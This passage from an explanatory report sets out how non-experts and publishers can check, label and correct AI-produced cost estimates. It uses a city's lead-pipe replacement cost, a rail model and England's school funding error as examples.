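If half of AI-built models had a consequential error, every amount in the last column would be a fifth as large, and even the full search would pay for itself when a mistake could cost $26,000. The loss should include losses to other people. A legislator who quotes a bad figure may suffer only embarrassment, while the state in the school lunch example would be $21.6 million short every year. For a loss that size, the 13-day search would be worthwhile even with a 1 percent chance of success.

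These amounts suggest different minimum checks for three uses.

| Use of the number | Minimum checks | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Private use, such as deciding whether an idea deserves more work | The user's own tests, and a label saying that nobody else has checked the number | The user |
| Publication in a news story, speech or leaflet | All of the above, plus a complete replication package, a rerun in an empty folder, a rebuild by another company's AI model, and a person who looks up the main assumptions in their sources | A named person who didn't build the model |
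| A bill or budget | All of the above, plus a programmer who reads the code, a subject expert who judges the method, results under other reasonable choices, and public files where the law allows | An independent expert as assurer and a named official as approver |

A model's output needs more checking when it is put to a more consequential use. The rail model might have been adequate for internal discussions, but officials then used it to decide how much money to demand from bidders. A councillor who asks an assistant for a rough figure on Monday and wants to quote it in a speech on Friday needs to complete the checks for publication first. If there isn't time, the councillor can leave the figure out or say which checks have not been done.

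### What anyone can test with a calculator

Suppose an assistant tells a city councillor that replacing the city's lead water pipes will cost $750 million. The city has 240,000 residents in 100,000 homes, and its records show lead pipes at 10,000 of them. A plumber charges about $7,500 to replace one.

The councillor can start by restating the figure per person or per item. It comes to $3,125 per resident, which sounds high but is hard to judge. It also comes to $75,000 per lead pipe, which is ten times the plumber's price. The best unit for this test is one whose price the user already knows or can get with a phone call.

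A non-expert can also compare the figure with a known total. If the city spends $900 million a year on everything, the pipes would take up five-sixths of a year's budget. That is a good reason to look further before repeating the estimate, though it doesn't prove the estimate wrong.

A non-expert can next check the list of assumptions, which takes no programming to read. In this case the list includes "100,000 service lines at $7,500 each", so the assistant has counted every home in the city. With 10,000 pipes, the cost is $75 million.

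The councillor can also ask which input could really be half as large, since halving any input in a simple multiplication halves the answer. The plumber's price probably couldn't be, but the number of pipes could easily be much lower, and the water department can supply a count.

A non-expert can also check a policy evaluation by asking what would make the effect half as large. If the claim is that the rural broadband fund raised coverage by 49 points, the effect would be about half that if similar places without the money had gained about 25 points. Asking the question leads the non-expert to look for the missing comparison group.

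For any amount of money that covers several years, it is worth asking which year's prices the model uses. A non-expert in the rail department could have asked that without knowing anything about the 500 scenarios.

Small errors will get past all of these tests. In 2023 England's Department for Education promised schools about 0.62 percent more than its budget could cover. A parent who divided the £59.6 billion total by the number of pupils would hardly have noticed the difference. But officials had the calculations. *Independent review to assess the error made*, by the accountant Peter Wyman, concludes that they had chances to do a sense check and should have used them to avoid the error.

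### How well people check an AI's work

The best evidence comes from the 2024 trial in which teams using ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without it. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* links this result to other studies of people making decisions with AI. In those studies, people working with AI often do no better than the AI alone, and sometimes do worse, because they trust it too much or too little.

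The trial measured the errors participants found but not their trust in ChatGPT, so it can't show how many believed a wrong answer from it. Every participant was offered co-authorship regardless of how well their team did, and nobody earned a bonus for finding errors. Some may therefore not have tried very hard, which may also be true of a legislator's aide with a deadline.

The trial used older AI models and included no real non-experts. Nobody seems to have run a similar trial with councillors or journalists. Until someone does, it is safer to assume that a non-expert who asks an assistant "Are you sure?" has not checked anything. The calculator tests are better because the user compares the answer with something the assistant didn't produce.

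### What assistants could do without being asked

Developers could make some checks automatic, since users who don't know what a merge is won't know to ask for them. An assistant could hold back the headline number until it had confirmed the user's definitions, counted the rows before and after each merge, compared the total with an official figure and had another model rebuild the calculation. It could also refuse to use made-up data in a final result.

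If the checks take 20 minutes, many users will switch to an assistant that answers in one minute. Someone who only wants to know whether an idea is worth pursuing also doesn't need every number checked first. A sensible compromise is for the assistant to show each number immediately, marked as unchecked, and run all the checks before putting it in a report, slide or press release. The user could skip checks, but the document would then list the ones that hadn't run.

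A more serious objection is that automatic checks can falsely reassure users. Suppose 20 of 100 estimates are wrong, and users who test them by hand catch 12, so eight get through. Now suppose the assistant first runs automatic checks that catch ten of the 20 errors, and puts a green tick on the rest of the estimates. Ten wrong estimates get through if the tick persuades users to stop testing, but only four if users keep testing and still catch 60 percent of the remaining errors.

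The National Audit Office concluded that managers in the rail department "took too much comfort" from reviews with a limited scope. An assistant should therefore state what has not been checked beside the number, instead of giving general approval. For example, it could write, "Two programs both produced $115.2 million, but nobody has checked the 80 percent figure." Developers could test whether users who see such a message catch more errors than users who see a tick.

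### Correcting a number people have already quoted

The Department for Education's error also shows what a correction involves. The department published its school funding formula for 2024–25 in July 2023, with a rise of 2.7 percent per pupil, but officials had made a mistake in processing forecast pupil numbers. Schools Week's *DfE made £370m error in school funding calculations* reports that the department found the mistake in September but did not announce it until about 5 p.m. on Friday, October 6, two days after the governing party's conference.

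That day, the department's top official wrote to the chair of Parliament's education committee. In the letter, the Department for Education's *National Funding Formula Update*, the official explained the cause, apologized and promised new allocations. Tes, an education magazine, reports that the department changed the figure in its published document to 1.9 percent. According to Hansard (2023), the official record of debates, ministers explained the error to Parliament. They also ordered the review by Wyman, who found that officials would almost certainly have caught the mistake if they had checked this step as carefully as the figures they published.

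Schools hadn't received the money yet, so they didn't have to return any, but some may have had to rethink their budgets. The department could contact everyone affected, because it sends every allocation to a known school or local authority. When a councillor gets a number from an AI assistant and a newspaper repeats it, nobody has a list of the people who relied on it.

Publishers can make later corrections easier by giving each estimate a date, a version number and a permanent web page, and by asking people who quote it to link there. They should also keep a list of the officials and reporters who received it. If a serious doubt arises, they can mark the page "under review" the same day instead of waiting weeks for a new figure.

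A correction should give the old number, the new one and the reason, and say whether the conclusion changes. For the school lunches, it could read:

"On March 3 we said that free lunches would cost the state $115.2 million a year. We now estimate $136.8 million, because our first estimate used the share of pupils who ate a school lunch when families had to pay. The plan would exceed the legislature's limit of $125 million."

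The publisher should send the correction to everyone on the list and put it at the top of the original page, where people and AI assistants looking for the old figure will find it. A legislator who used the number in a debate should correct it in the same chamber, and a newspaper should print a notice and correct the online article. If the bill comes to a vote before the correction is ready, the sponsor should tell members that the figure is in doubt.
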